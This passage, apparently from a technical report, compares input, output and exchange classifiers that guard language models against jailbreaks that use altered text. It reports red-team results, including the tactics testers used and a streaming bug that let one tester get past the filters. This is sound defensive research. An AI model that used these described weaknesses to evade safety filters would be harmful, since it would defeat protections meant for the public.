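A smaller model trained as a filter can outperform a larger model used as a judge, even though larger models generally recover damaged words better. *Constitutional Classifiers* compares trained classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku with three judges based on the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One judge had only instructions, another reasoned before answering, and the third received 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more hostile prompts than any of the judges, and they added the fewest refusals and the least computation.

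When the team trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, robustness rose with each increase in size. Among classifiers that check the prompt, larger models also had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks. The ability to read altered text and training on what to block therefore both seem to matter, and a large general-purpose model may have only the first. GPT-4.1's large drop on Polish text is another reason to test a judge on altered text before relying on it.

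Written reasoning may also improve a filter only slightly, despite the delay. In the SingGuard tests, it reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's false positive rate from 5.4% to 4.2% on the team's own queries, but it took seconds instead of milliseconds. That delay is easier to justify for the few prompts that a faster filter has flagged.

### Checking the answer

A model usually answers in ordinary spelling even when the user has altered the question. A filter that checks the answer can then read clean text and detect harmful content without decoding the question, even if no developer anticipated the alteration.

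*Constitutional Classifiers* measures how much each layer of defense adds, using a random sample of prompts from people who had tried to get past an earlier version. With safety training alone, about 14% of attempts succeeded. A classifier on the prompt reduced that to 2%, and adding a second one on the answer reduced it to 0.5%. The most successful participants had mostly reworded their questions or asked for very long answers, so the figures describe answer checks in general rather than their effect on altered spelling.

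Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, and a filter can't take back words the user has already read. The answer classifier therefore produces a score *p* after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score crosses the threshold. By the end of training, the classifier's prediction at token *t* is the highest score so far:

score at *t* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ)

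This matches how the system works in use, since a low score later can't undo an earlier stop. The system around the classifier also has to work properly. During testing, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant seemed to have defeated the whole system because of it.

Checking only the answer can also fail, because a prompt can ask for a disguised answer, and some disguised answers are impossible to understand without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with the exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt. Their ordinary prompt classifier did well at judging the two together without special training.

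In a comparison of four systems, paid testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A failure counted as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Added computing (older system = 100) | Serious failures | Tester queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompt and answer checked separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
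| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older design here added about as much computing as the original version's 23.7%, the last system would add less than 1%, because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

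The evidence that the last system is also the most robust is weaker, because serious failures were rare. If it and the older design were equally robust, and each query were an independent attempt, the last system would have at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed during testing.

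Refusals fell from 0.38% in the original paper, but the new design accounts for little of that drop, because the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The last system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may face a higher refusal rate than the overall figure.

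Checking an AI agent's answer may come too late, because the answer can be a command that deletes a file, and stopping the command halfway doesn't bring the file back. The system therefore has to finish the check before it runs the command. Partly for this reason, SingGuard uses the query check as its main defence and the response check as a backstop.

### Comparing the options

The figures in the table are the best available, but they come from different tests, so a lower number in one row doesn't prove that option is better.

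| Option | Alterations absent from training | Delay | Computing cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered copies | Over 95% of held-out attempts refused, but of many kinds | None added | Extra training only | 0.38 points more refusals in the original Anthropic system |
| Hardened tokenizer | Not measured separately | 19 to 92 ms for the whole classifier | Probably small | Set to 1% in Meta's test |
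| Byte-level filter | No filter tested | Not measured | Almost five times as many positions in English | Not measured |
| Judge that writes out its reasoning | Not measured separately | 3.6 to 7.2 s | Higher than for a quick classifier | 4% and 33% in the SingGuard tests |
| Check on prompt and answer together | Not measured by type of alteration | Not reported; runs as the model writes | 3.5% of the older system's added cost | 0.05% of traffic refused |

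Training on altered copies is the easiest improvement to recommend because it adds no delay and works with any trained filter. Checking the prompt and answer together is the most promising protection against unanticipated alterations, and it has the best overhead figures from real use. The two methods work well together because the answer check can catch some of what the prompt check misses. A byte-level filter is attractive but still needs a direct test.

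None of these studies compared all five options on the same altered prompts. A fair comparison would apply each class of alteration to hostile and harmless text, leave one class out of training at a time, and set every filter to the same false positive rate on the altered harmless text. It would also time the filters on the same hardware.

Such a test would need far more harmless text than most current tests have. In PL-Guard, which has 200 safe texts, one false alarm changes the false positive rate by half a percentage point. Even with 10,000 altered harmless prompts, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise only about ten false alarms, and chance could easily make that seven or thirteen.
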